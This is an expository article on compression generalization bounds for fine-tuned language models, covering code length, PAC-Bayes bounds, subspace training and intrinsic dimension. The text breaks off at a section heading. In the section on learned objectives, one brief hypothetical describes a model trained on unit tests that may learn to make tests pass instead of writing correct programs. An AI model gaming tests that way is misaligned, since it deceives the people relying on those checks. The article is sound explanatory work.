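# Subspace-compression generalization bounds as a measure of what fine-tuning adds to a language model

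## What a generalization bound says about a fine-tuned model

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new data. It depends only on the training data and the model, and holds with a probability chosen beforehand, such as 95%. For large neural networks, most bounds are useless because they are higher than the error of random guessing. Compression bounds, however, become informative when the trained model has a description that is short relative to the number of training examples. For a fine-tuned language model, the description need only cover the changes made by fine-tuning, so its length in bits measures what fine-tuning added.

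The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains example sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. For example, "The Bill's book has a red cover" is labelled unacceptable. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced the corpus, took the labels wherever possible from the linguists who had published the sentences. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to predict these labels using CoLA's 8,551 training sentences. They obtained a guarantee that the model's error rate on new sentences is at most 38.89%. When they used the same sentences and architecture but started from random weights, the guarantee weakened to 53.42%. The difference between the two figures comes from the pretrained weights, which GPT-2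 had before it was trained on any labelled sentences. This comparison leaves open how much the model learned from the 8,551 sentences themselves.

### The base model and the adapter

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter phase of training on data for a narrower purpose, such as labelled sentences or worked mathematics problems.

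Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If $W_0$ stands for the weights after pretraining, fine-tuning produces $W_0 + \Delta W$. Training can overwrite $W_0$, or it can leave $W_0$ frozen and store the update $\Delta W$ separately as an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes the second method as training a small set of new parameters while the pretrained weights stay fixed. In the CoLA experiment, 30,000 trained numbers determined the whole update, whereas the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. An adapter turns a specific base model into a specific fine-tuned model, and it is of no use by itself because the knowledge of English is in $W_0$.

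### Risk and the generalization gap

A hypothesis, written $h$, is one fully specified trained model: base model, adapter and every setting that affects the output. Its risk is its average loss. For CoLA the loss can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that risk is simply the error rate. There are two averages to keep apart. Empirical risk is the average over the $m$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that produced them:

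$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h, x_i), \qquad R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h, x)\big].$$

Anyone with the training set can compute $\hat{R}(h)$, but computing $R(h)$ would require the distribution, which nobody has. The difference $R(h) - \hat{R}(h)$ is the generalization gap. If a model mislabels 5% of its training sentences and would mislabel 25% of all sentences of that kind, its gap is 20 percentage points, and a good part of its apparent skill comes from memorizing the training set.

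Researchers usually estimate population risk by counting a model's errors on held-out labelled examples, which normally gives a more precise figure than any bound. A bound is still useful because it is computed from the training data, so it must rely on some property of the model that keeps the gap between training error and population risk small, and it measures that property.

The guarantee covers only examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The standard theory assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which for CoLA means sentences of the sort that linguists invent to make a point about grammar. *GLUE* (2018), the suite of nine language tasks through which most researchers use CoLA, scores models on CoLA's in-domain and out-of-domain test sentences together, but a bound computed from the training set covers only the in-domain ones.

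A bound is vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. With two labels, guessing is wrong half the time, so a bound of 38.89% is non-vacuous and one of 53.42% is vacuous. This low standard can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports class counts showing that 70.5% of the CoLA training sentences carry the more common label, so a rule that always gives that label errs on about 30% of them. The 38.89% bound for the fine-tuned GPT-2 is therefore non-vacuous but does not establish that the model beats this rule. The model very likely does, as the bound is only an upper limit on its error. On Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 35.27% from 363,846 training pairs. A constant answer errs on 36.9% of those pairs,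 slightly more than the bound, so here the guarantee also beats a constant answer.

### Why counting parameters fails

The classical way to bound the gap between empirical and population risk is to consider the whole class of models that the architecture can express, rather than the particular model that training produced. A class's capacity is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data, and in neural networks it grows with the number of weights. If the capacity is small relative to the training set, then with high probability the gap is small for every model in the class at once, including the one that training selects.

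Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how badly this fails for networks of practical size. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels of the training images with random ones. Nothing remained to learn. They then trained standard networks on the result with the settings they had used for the true labels. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters, and with the usual devices against overfitting switched off, behaved as follows:

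| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20% accuracy on about a million random labels, even though the experimenters had not retuned the training procedure.

A guarantee that depends only on the class must cover both networks in the table, because they belong to the same class. The network trained on random labels has an empirical risk of zero and a population risk of about 90%, so any limit on the gap between the two risks that holds for every member of the class must allow a gap of about 90 points. That same limit applies to the network that learned to recognize photographs. Guarantees based on the stability of the training algorithm have a similar problem if their measure of stability ignores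 the labels.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the experiment contradicts none of the classical theorems. It shows that the theory's condition, a model class of small capacity, does not hold for these networks.

An adapter with few parameters may still be able to memorize its training data, so the relevant measure is how many bits those parameters actually carry. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the textbook example of the curves $\sin \alpha x$, which have infinite capacity with only one adjustable number, $\alpha$, because the endless digits of a real number can encode any amount of data. Real adapters have finite precision, but in the experiments of *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters still stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits of random data per trained number. At a similar rate,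 the 30,000 numbers of the CoLA experiment would have room to memorize all 8,551 labels several times over, though the comparison is rough because both the adapter and the base model differ.

### Description length

Counting those bits requires a code, a rule that assigns each hypothesis a string of zeros and ones. Compression bounds use prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Suppose there are four possible models, with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. A receiver who reads 110010 can split it only into 110, 0 and 10, without any marks to show where a codeword ends. The prefix property limits how many codewords can be short. If each codeword of $k$ bits has weight $2^{-k}$, the weights must sum to at most 1 (here 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1), so at most $2^k$ hypotheses can have codewords of $k$ bits or fewer.

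Only a limited number of hypotheses can have short codewords, a limit that counting parameters could not provide. There are $2^{8551}$ ways to assign two labels to the CoLA sentences. At most $2^{1000}$ hypotheses have codewords of up to 1,000 bits, and each produces one assignment. If the labels were coin flips, the chance that any of these hypotheses fitted all of them would be at most $2^{-7551}$, which is effectively zero. A model that has a short codeword and still fits its labels has therefore almost certainly captured some regularity in them.

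Sterkenburg and colleagues object that description length depends on the encoding. A different code would give the same model a long codeword and some memorizing network a short one, so no individual model is simple or complex in itself. This is correct, and it is why a compression bound requires a code fixed before anyone has seen the data. The counting argument above holds for any such code. If the code is badly chosen, the bound is still valid, but it is vacuous because the trained model's codeword is long.

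The code length $C(h)$ is the number of bits that $h$ takes up under the chosen code. The ideal code length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $h$. A million repetitions of "01" have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the code length under any working code is an upper bound on it, up to a small overhead for the decoder.

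For fine-tuning, the relevant version is conditional. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs $h$ given the base model as input. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies a close relative, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to a pretrained model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base models it tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of only 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Such a program may contain a prompt or a few training examples instead of an adapter, and its length does not include the standard software libraries it calls. Like code lengths, these program lengths are only upper limits, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

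### A sender, a receiver and a shared base model

Imagine two people who each have a copy of the small GPT-2. One of them fine-tunes hers on CoLA and wants the other to have the resulting model. She could send all 124 million weights, which at 16 bits each comes to about 248 megabytes. But he has most of this already. If the two have agreed in advance on how 30,000 numbers determine an update, and if she rounds each number to one of four values, then 2 bits per number will do, and the message shrinks to 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes. He decodes it, adds the update to his own copy, and has exactly her model. (The rounding is for illustration. Cleverer codes get by with less.)

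*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) treats fine-tuning as the encoder, the adapter as the message, and the frozen base model as side information that the sender and receiver share. The length of the message therefore depends on the receiver's base model. If that model could already judge sentences as well as the sender's model does after training, the sender would need to send almost nothing, and the short message would not mean that the final model can do little. We also can't safely guess which base model will need the longer message. In the paper's experiments, preserving 90% of the gain from fine-tuning on mathematics took 0.41 bits per adapter value with the general model Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version specialised for mathematics.

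The sender can instead send the training data and let the receiver repeat the fine-tuning, which sometimes takes fewer bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that storing an update to their smallest model takes about $3 \times 10^9$ bits even at one bit per weight, while the GSM8K data they trained on take about $3 \times 10^7$. A measured code length can thus exceed what fine-tuning added by a factor of a hundred, only because the code is inefficient.

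### Two readings of the bits

Suppose a good code compresses an adapter to a few thousand bits, and the resulting bound is far from vacuous. There are two ways to understand what those bits describe.

On the objective reading, the bits describe the objective that the model learned during fine-tuning. The code length limits how complex that objective can be, given everything the base model already contained. On the fit reading, the bits describe an adjustment that lowers the average loss on one distribution of data. The code length would then show how few bits can bring this base model to that loss, but not what the model does or aims at on other data.

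A model's "learned objective" is the goal, if there is one, that best accounts for its behavior, including its behavior on inputs unlike its training data. This is different from the loss that training minimized. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass unit tests may have learned to write correct programs, or it may have learned to make tests pass. The two goals lead to different behavior only when a test is faulty. The definition includes inputs unlike the training data because otherwise "do well on the training distribution" would count as the objective of every model with low risk.

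Differences of this kind are common even in plain classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. Many did about equally well on ordinary test pairs. On pairs designed to expose shortcuts, some treated any two sentences with the same words as equivalent, so that "The dog scared the cat" would imply "The dog was scared by the cat", while others used syntax. The groups also differed somewhat on ordinary data, so the separation is not clean. Juneja and colleagues call these behaviors strategies rather than objectives, with good reason, since a classifier that matches words is not obviously pursuing anything. A fine-tuned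 model may likewise be a set of habits that no single goal summarizes, or may behave as if it had one goal in some settings and another elsewhere. In either case it has no learned objective in the sense defined here, although its adapter still has a code length and its population risk still has a bound.

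## How a short code becomes a guarantee

Both readings assume that a short code limits a model's population risk. The proof uses one inequality from probability theory and a rule for dividing a small chance of failure among many hypotheses. Lotfi and colleagues give the full proof in an appendix to their GPT-2 paper.

### One hypothesis chosen in advance

Suppose the loss on any single example lies between $a$ and $a + \Delta$, so that $\Delta$ is the width of its range. For an error rate, $\Delta = 1$. Take a hypothesis $h$ that somebody wrote down before seeing any data, and draw $m$ examples independently from $\mathcal{D}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities with a limited range, says how unlikely it is that the empirical risk understates the population risk by $t$ or more:

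$$\Pr\big[R(h) \ge \hat{R}(h) + t\big] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

With CoLA's 8,551 sentences and a 5% chance of failure, $t$ is 1.3 percentage points. If the hypothesis were chosen independently of the sample, its error rate on the sample would be a very good estimate of its error rate in general, which is why held-out test sets work.

A trained model is different, because training selected it for doing well on these examples. Imagine 1,000 classifiers that guess at random on ten sentences with two possible labels. Each has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Someone who picks the best classifier after seeing the results will therefore probably get one with a perfect score, even though it only guesses. A guarantee for the selected model has to account for all the models that training might have selected instead.

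### Dividing the failure probability

Let $\delta$ be the overall chance of failure we accept, say 5%. Before seeing the data, we give every hypothesis $h$ a weight $P(h)$, such that the weights sum to at most 1. These weights are the prior. The proof works for any such choice, so they need not express anyone's beliefs.

Now allow each hypothesis a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$, and choose its margin $t(h)$ accordingly:

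$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\,t(h)^2}{\Delta^2}\right) = P(h)\,\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t(h) = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The chance that at least one hypothesis exceeds its margin is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. That sum is $\sum_h P(h)\,\delta \le \delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, all hypotheses stay within their margins together, including whichever one training produces:

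$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the training sample. For at most a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples, at least one hypothesis exceeds its limit.

The four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 from the earlier example show how the division works. With 1,000 training examples, $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the four models receive these margins:

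| Codeword | $P(h)$ | Share of $\delta$ | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2.5% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1.25% | 4.7 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0.625% | 5.0 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0.625% | 5.0 |

Halving a model's weight widens its margin only a little, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the weight. With enough examples, even a model with a weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$ can still have a narrow margin.

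If finitely many hypotheses all have the same weight, $\ln 1/P(h)$ is the logarithm of their number, and the bound again depends on the size of the class. With unequal weights, the class can be enormous and the model that training finds can still have a large weight, and therefore a narrow margin. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term soft inductive bias for keeping a flexible class of models and favoring its simpler members instead of forbidding the complicated ones.

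### From a code to a prior

The Kraft inequality states that the weights $2^{-L(h)}$ of a prefix code sum to at most 1, where $L(h)$ is the length in bits of the codeword for $h$. Every prefix code therefore gives a valid prior, $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$. The term $\ln 1/P(h)$ is then $L(h) \ln 2$, the codeword's length converted from bits to nats.

An ordinary compressed file is not quite a codeword in this sense, because one file may begin with the entire contents of another. The sender can repair this by announcing the file's length first. For a file of 14,400 bits, she writes 13 zeros followed by the 14 binary digits of the number 14,400. The receiver counts the zeros, learns from them how many digits to read, and then knows where the file will end. The announcement takes 27 bits here, and for a file of $C$ bits it takes about $2\log_2 C$. Hence, to within a bit,

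$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h).$$

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, reach the same expression from a more ambitious starting point. They take as their prior $P(h) = 2^{-K(h)}/Z$, where $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, counting only self-delimiting programs, and $Z$ is the sum that normalizes the weights. This universal prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on inductive inference in the 1960s. By the Kraft inequality $Z \le 1$, so dividing by it can only raise the weights, and $\ln 1/P(h) \le K(h)\ln 2$. The length of the compressed file with its announcement is an upper limit on $K(h)$, which gives the expression above. (The GPT-2 paper prints the prior as $P(h) \le 2^{-K(h)}$. That inequality points the wrong way for this step, and the earlier version with $Z$ is the one to use.)

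The universal prior makes the bound sound deeper than it needs to. Using the prior weights defined by the actual code gives the same number without Kolmogorov complexity.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and single models

PAC-Bayes bounds cover a distribution $Q$ over hypotheses. To make a prediction, one draws a model at random from $Q$, and the bound limits the average risk of such draws. In the version due to David McAllester, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

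$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat{R}(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{m}{\delta} + 2}{2m-1}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ departs from the prior, and it can also be measured in bits. Suppose that 1,024 models fit the data equally well and that each has a prior weight of $2^{-30}$. Sending any one of them takes 30 bits. But if the sender is free to send any of them, her choice can carry 10 bits of another message. Subtracting those 10 bits leaves 20, which is the divergence when $Q$ spreads its weight evenly over the 1,024 models.

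When $Q$ puts all its weight on one model, the sender has no choice of model, and the divergence is $\ln 1/P(h)$. McAllester's bound then differs from the compression bound only in its small terms. With 500,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the difference is about 22 bits.

This reduction fails if the network's weights are real numbers and the prior over them is Gaussian. Any exact setting of the weights then has probability zero, and its divergence from the prior is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds with such priors therefore apply to networks with random noise in their weights, which are not the networks people use. Rounding the weights removes this problem because rounded weights form a discrete set, and each member can have positive prior probability. The union-bound proof does not involve $Q$, and its guarantee covers a single deterministic model, the one the receiver decodes.

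### A budget in bits

Solving the bound for the code length gives the number of bits that a model may take up if the gap is to stay below some permitted value $g$:

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le \frac{2m g^2}{\Delta^2} - \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With 500,000 training examples, an error rate as the loss ($\Delta = 1$), 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) and a permitted gap of 0.1, or ten percentage points, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 3.0. Dividing the difference by $\ln 2$ gives 14,423 bits. Announcing the length uses some of these and leaves about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. At 2 bits per number, that is enough for about 7,200 trained numbers. If a model of that size errs on 5% of its training examples, its error rate on new ones is at most 15%, with 95% confidence.

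With the same model size but only 5,000 examples, the square root would be ten times larger, so the gap would be 1 and the bound would permit an error rate of 100%. A gap of 0.1 allows a model size of about one bit for every 35 examples, which is roughly 230 bits for CoLA and 10,500 bits for the 363,846 question pairs of QQP.

Halving the gap divides the budget by four, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% reduces it by only 16 bits.

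### Reading the bits off a published bound

Papers often report a bound without the code length behind it. If $B$ is the published bound and $\hat{R}(h)$ the training error, the gap is $B - \hat{R}(h)$, and

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(h)} = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\,2m\left(\frac{B-\hat{R}(h)}{\Delta}\right)^{2} - \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

When the paper omits the training error as well, setting it to zero gives the largest code length that the bound could conceal.

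For GPT-2 fine-tuned on CoLA, a bound of 38.89% from 8,551 sentences means that the compressed adapter takes up at most about 3,700 bits at $\delta = 0.05$. That is about an eighth of a bit for each of the 30,000 trained numbers, so nearly all of them must have had the same value after rounding. Storing the 8,551 labels would take about 7,500 bits, even with a code that exploits their uneven split. The compressed adapter therefore has less than half the space needed to memorize every label, although its parameter count suggested ample room.

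The same calculation is much less informative for QQP because, with a large sample, small changes in the assumed training error shift the answer by many thousands of bits. The bound of 35.27% would be consistent with a code of up to 130,000 bits, more than four per trained number. If the model erred on 20% of its training pairs, that maximum would drop to about 24,400 bits.

The inversion also goes wrong if the published figure came from another formula. The appendix to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* reports an error bound of 11.6% and a compressed size of 0.4 kilobytes, about 3,300 bits, for a network that classifies MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. For 3,300 bits, the square-root formula gives a gap of 13.8 points, which already exceeds the published bound. The results differ because the paper used a bound by Olivier Catoni, which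 is tighter for models with few training errors.

The reason for the difference is easiest to see for a model with no training errors at all. A fixed hypothesis with population risk $p$ gets all $m$ examples right with probability $(1-p)^m \le e^{-pm}$. Setting this equal to $P(h)\,\delta$ and taking the union bound as before gives

$$R(h) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m},$$

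without a square root. A model that used the whole budget of 14,400 bits and made no mistake on its 500,000 examples would have a guaranteed error rate of 2% instead of 10%.

### What the proof requires

Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$. Separately collected sentences may come close to independence, but ten rewordings of one mathematics problem do not count as ten examples. Neither do ten consecutive tokens of a text, since each token depends on those before it. In their GPT-2 experiments on ordinary text, Lotfi and colleagues therefore treated a whole document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Azuma's inequality, which allows each token to depend on earlier ones. Each token then counts as an example, which tightens the bounds. However,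 the guarantee limits only the average loss when the next token is redrawn after each context that occurred in training, and it does not extend to new contexts.

The loss must also have a known range. Error rates and pass-or-fail checks of an answer have one, but the usual training loss of language models does not, because it can be arbitrarily large when a model assigns almost no probability to the correct token. Mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions restores a limit. The budget shrinks with the square of the range's width, $\Delta$. At $\Delta = 10$, the 14,400 bits for a gap of 0.1 become about 120.

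The most delicate condition is that the prior, and therefore the code, must not be adjusted to the data. Otherwise, one could assign the codeword 0 to whatever model training produced and report a length of one bit. The decoder is part of the code, and for an adapter it includes the base model, the random seed that determines the subspace, and the decompression software. None of these counts toward the length if it was in place before anyone drew the fine-tuning examples. A base model whose pretraining text contained those examples violates the condition.

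Data can legitimately shape the prior if the prior is trained on one part of the sample and the bound is computed from the rest. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues did this for CIFAR10, training the prior on 80% of the images, and their bound fell from 58.2% to 16.6%. But the best bound came from a subspace of dimension zero, meaning that the final model was the pretrained one with nothing added, so the calculation was an ordinary test on held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that such bounds explain nothing about generalization beyond what the prior already explains. In fine-tuning, the base model plays a similar role to this prior, although it was trained on other data.

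Researchers usually try several subspace dimensions, learning rates and rounding schemes, then keep the combination with the lowest bound. That choice depends on the data, so the code has to include it, which adds only $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ options listed in advance. Lotfi and colleagues searched 576 combinations of settings for their GPT-2 pretraining bounds, which adds just over 9 bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 existing base models after seeing the results would likewise add about 10 bits.

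The proof places no condition on how a hypothesis was found, because the bound holds for all hypotheses at once. Training can use gradient descent with any number of passes over the data, or reinforcement learning, as long as the loss accounts for the randomness in generated answers. The appendix to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* compares networks trained on small random batches with networks trained on the full dataset at each step. On MNIST the bound was 11.6% for random batches and between 11.2% and 12.5% for full-batch training. This generality limits the objective reading, because two training procedures that reward different things receive the same bound if they yield equally long codes and equal training losses.

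### From Occam's razor to language models

Learning theorists call these results Occam bounds, after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem extended them to distributions over models in the late 1990s. Bounds for deep networks remained vacuous until 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy searched for a distribution that covers a large region of well-performing weights around a trained network. They obtained an error bound of 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. This bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from that distribution.

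In 2018 Arora and colleagues used the fact that trained networks tolerate small disturbances to compress them, and proved bounds for the compressed versions. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes by deleting many of a network's weights, rounding the rest, and counting the bits. Their bound on the ImageNet error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 categories. Their CIFAR10 bound was still 100%. Lotfi and colleagues trained in a random subspace instead of deleting weights, and lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5% and the CIFAR10 bound to 58.2%. Their later papers applied the method to language models.

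### Nagarajan and Kolter's objection

The union bound is a uniform convergence argument, meaning one that shows empirical and population risk are close for every hypothesis in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) doubt that any such argument can fully explain why ordinary large networks generalize. Their main argument is a set of examples in which uniform convergence provably fails. They also trained networks on MNIST and found that test error fell as the training set grew, while several well-known bounds increased.

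The simplest example is artificial. Inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution that is symmetric around zero. A learner receives a sample $S$ and outputs a classifier that labels every input correctly except the mirror image $-x$ of each training input $x$. A fresh input has zero probability of matching one of these mirror images, so the population risk is zero. The training error is also zero, so the learner generalizes perfectly. But the sample $S'$ made up of the mirror images is just as likely as $S$, and the classifier trained on $S$ mislabels every input in it. A two-sided bound has to limit the gap between training error and population risk for every classifier the learner might output on nearly every sample. It cannot exclude all such pairs of classifier and sample, so it must allow a gap of 1.

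Nagarajan and Kolter prove a similar result for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. Its weights combine the correct direction with noise accumulated from the training inputs, and it misclassifies every one of those inputs when their noise is reversed. They found the same behavior in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. With spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, the network misclassified every training point after they moved it to the other sphere and changed its label, but it classified all the moved points correctly when the outer radius was 2.

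Unequal prior weights do not avoid this problem. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/2$ makes the compression bound two-sided. The bound then applies to the classifier trained on $S$ and the sample $S'$, where the gap is close to 1. The margin $t(h)$ must be at least that large, so $\ln 1/P(h)$ is at least about $2m$. Any code fixed in advance therefore needs at least roughly 2.9 bits per training example for nearly all of the classifiers this learner produces. Nagarajan and Kolter reach the same conclusion about bounds that differ from one hypothesis to another, and about the standard ways of converting PAC-Bayes bounds to deterministic networks. This makes sense, because a classifier that errs on the mirror image of each training input has to store its whole training set.

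The prior helps with models that have short codes. Setting the noisy weights of the linear classifier to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters, a small test error and a non-vacuous bound. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but point out that the bound does not fully explain why the original classifier works. They suspect that earlier successes with compressed networks also came about because compression removed the noise. Wilson is more optimistic and holds that PAC-Bayes and related bounds can rigorously characterize the generalization of deep networks. That seems right about the random-label experiments, where the two networks can be distinguished by code length, but it does not settle whether the bounds can characterize the generalization of an uncompressed network whose weights contain noise from its training data.

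Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose a way to connect the two. Let $h$ be the original model and $q$ a simpler substitute. The generalization gap of $h$ splits into three parts:

$$R(h)-\hat{R}(h) = \big[R(h)-R(q)\big] + \big[R(q)-\hat{R}(q)\big] + \big[\hat{R}(q)-\hat{R}(h)\big].$$

If $q$ is the compressed model, the compression bound bounds the middle bracket, and anyone with the training set can compute the last one. The first bracket compares the two models on new data and requires a separate argument. Negrea and colleagues give such arguments for two theoretical examples, one of them a linear regression in which the substitute is the model that the same data would have produced without noise in the labels. The code length alone does not provide a comparable argument for language models.

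Someone who fine-tunes inside a subspace and rounds the result can avoid the first bracket by using the compressed model itself, which the guarantee covers. That guarantee does not extend to the adapter that unrestricted fine-tuning would have produced from the same base model and data, and the bit count describes only the compressed adapter.

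## Training in a small subspace of the weights

A compression bound covers only the model that the receiver decodes, so the adapter should have a short description by the time training ends. Subspace training achieves this by letting a short vector of trained numbers determine every weight in the network:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw.$$

Here $\theta$ contains all $D$ weights of the trained model, $\theta_0$ contains their starting values, and $w$ contains the $d$ numbers that training adjusts. $P$ is a fixed matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, unrelated to the prior $P(h)$. Each column is a direction in weight space, and the matching coordinate of $w$ sets how far the weights move in that direction. In fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ is the base model and $Pw$ is the adapter. Training starts at $w = 0$, where the model is identical to the base model.

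At each step the optimizer computes the gradient for all $D$ weights, as in ordinary training, and multiplies it by the transpose of $P$ to get the gradient for $w$. Every weight can change, but together they can change in only $d$ independent ways. The finished model has a shorter description, but it is the same size and runs no faster.

For the smallest GPT-2 and 30,000 coordinates, $P$ would have 3.7 trillion entries, far more than the model has weights. But it adds nothing to the message, because sender and receiver can both generate it from the random seed they agreed on.

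### The intrinsic dimension of a task

Training along a few random directions can be enough to reach a good model. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) shows how with a toy problem. Take 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and suppose the loss is zero exactly when the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Substituting $\theta_0 + Pw$ for the weights turns these conditions into ten linear equations in $d$ unknowns, which have a solution for almost every random $P$ once $d$ reaches 10. Geometrically, the zero-loss settings form a flat set of 990 dimensions in the 1,000-dimensional weight space, and a random subspace of at least ten dimensions almost always meets it.

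Nobody can calculate this number for a real network, so Li and colleagues measured it. They trained the same network repeatedly with larger and larger $d$ and recorded the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. This is the intrinsic dimension, often written $d_{90}$. They had first tried to match ordinary training fully, but tiny differences in accuracy changed the smallest $d$ a lot, and it could come close to $D$ when the baseline was very well tuned.

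On MNIST, a network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Across 20 networks of different widths and depths, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, while the number of weights varied by a factor of 24. Li and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, measuring success by training accuracy. Memorizing random labels for 50,000 images took 190,000 coordinates, or 3.8 per label. Unlike the capacity of the model class, the intrinsic dimension therefore distinguishes learning from memorizing.

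Li and colleagues already treated $d$ as an upper bound on the minimum description length of a solution, though they counted it in degrees of freedom rather than bits. At a fixed precision, the two differ by a constant factor. Two random seeds and 750 numbers of 32 bits specify their MNIST network, so it fits into 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793. The 750 coordinates take 24,000 bits, for which the square-root bound with 50,000 examples allows a gap of 41 percentage points. Even with a training error of 12%, the bound would guarantee an error rate of at most 53%, well below the 90% of random guessing. The random-label network would take about 6 million bits, and its bound is vacuous, as it must be for random labels. Storing those labels directly would take only about 166,000 bits, so 32 bits per coordinate can be a very wasteful code.

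A measured intrinsic dimension also depends on how well the optimizer searches. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension without reference to training, as the smallest dimension at which a random flat subspace meets the set of solutions with probability one. They then trained small "student" networks to imitate a known "teacher" network, a setting where they could bound the true value. For a teacher with 20 hidden units and 20-dimensional inputs, and a student with 100 hidden units, the true value lies between 460 and 520, and the value they measured with gradient descent fell inside that range. With 30- or 50-dimensional inputs, gradient descent needed a subspace with more dimensions than the upper bound, because it did not find the solutions that existed in smaller subspaces.

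In the same experiments, pruning a network to its largest weights and retraining those often reached a low loss with fewer trained numbers than training in a random subspace. However, encoding the pruned network also requires recording which weights remain, which is unnecessary with a random subspace.

### Fine-tuning with a few hundred coordinates

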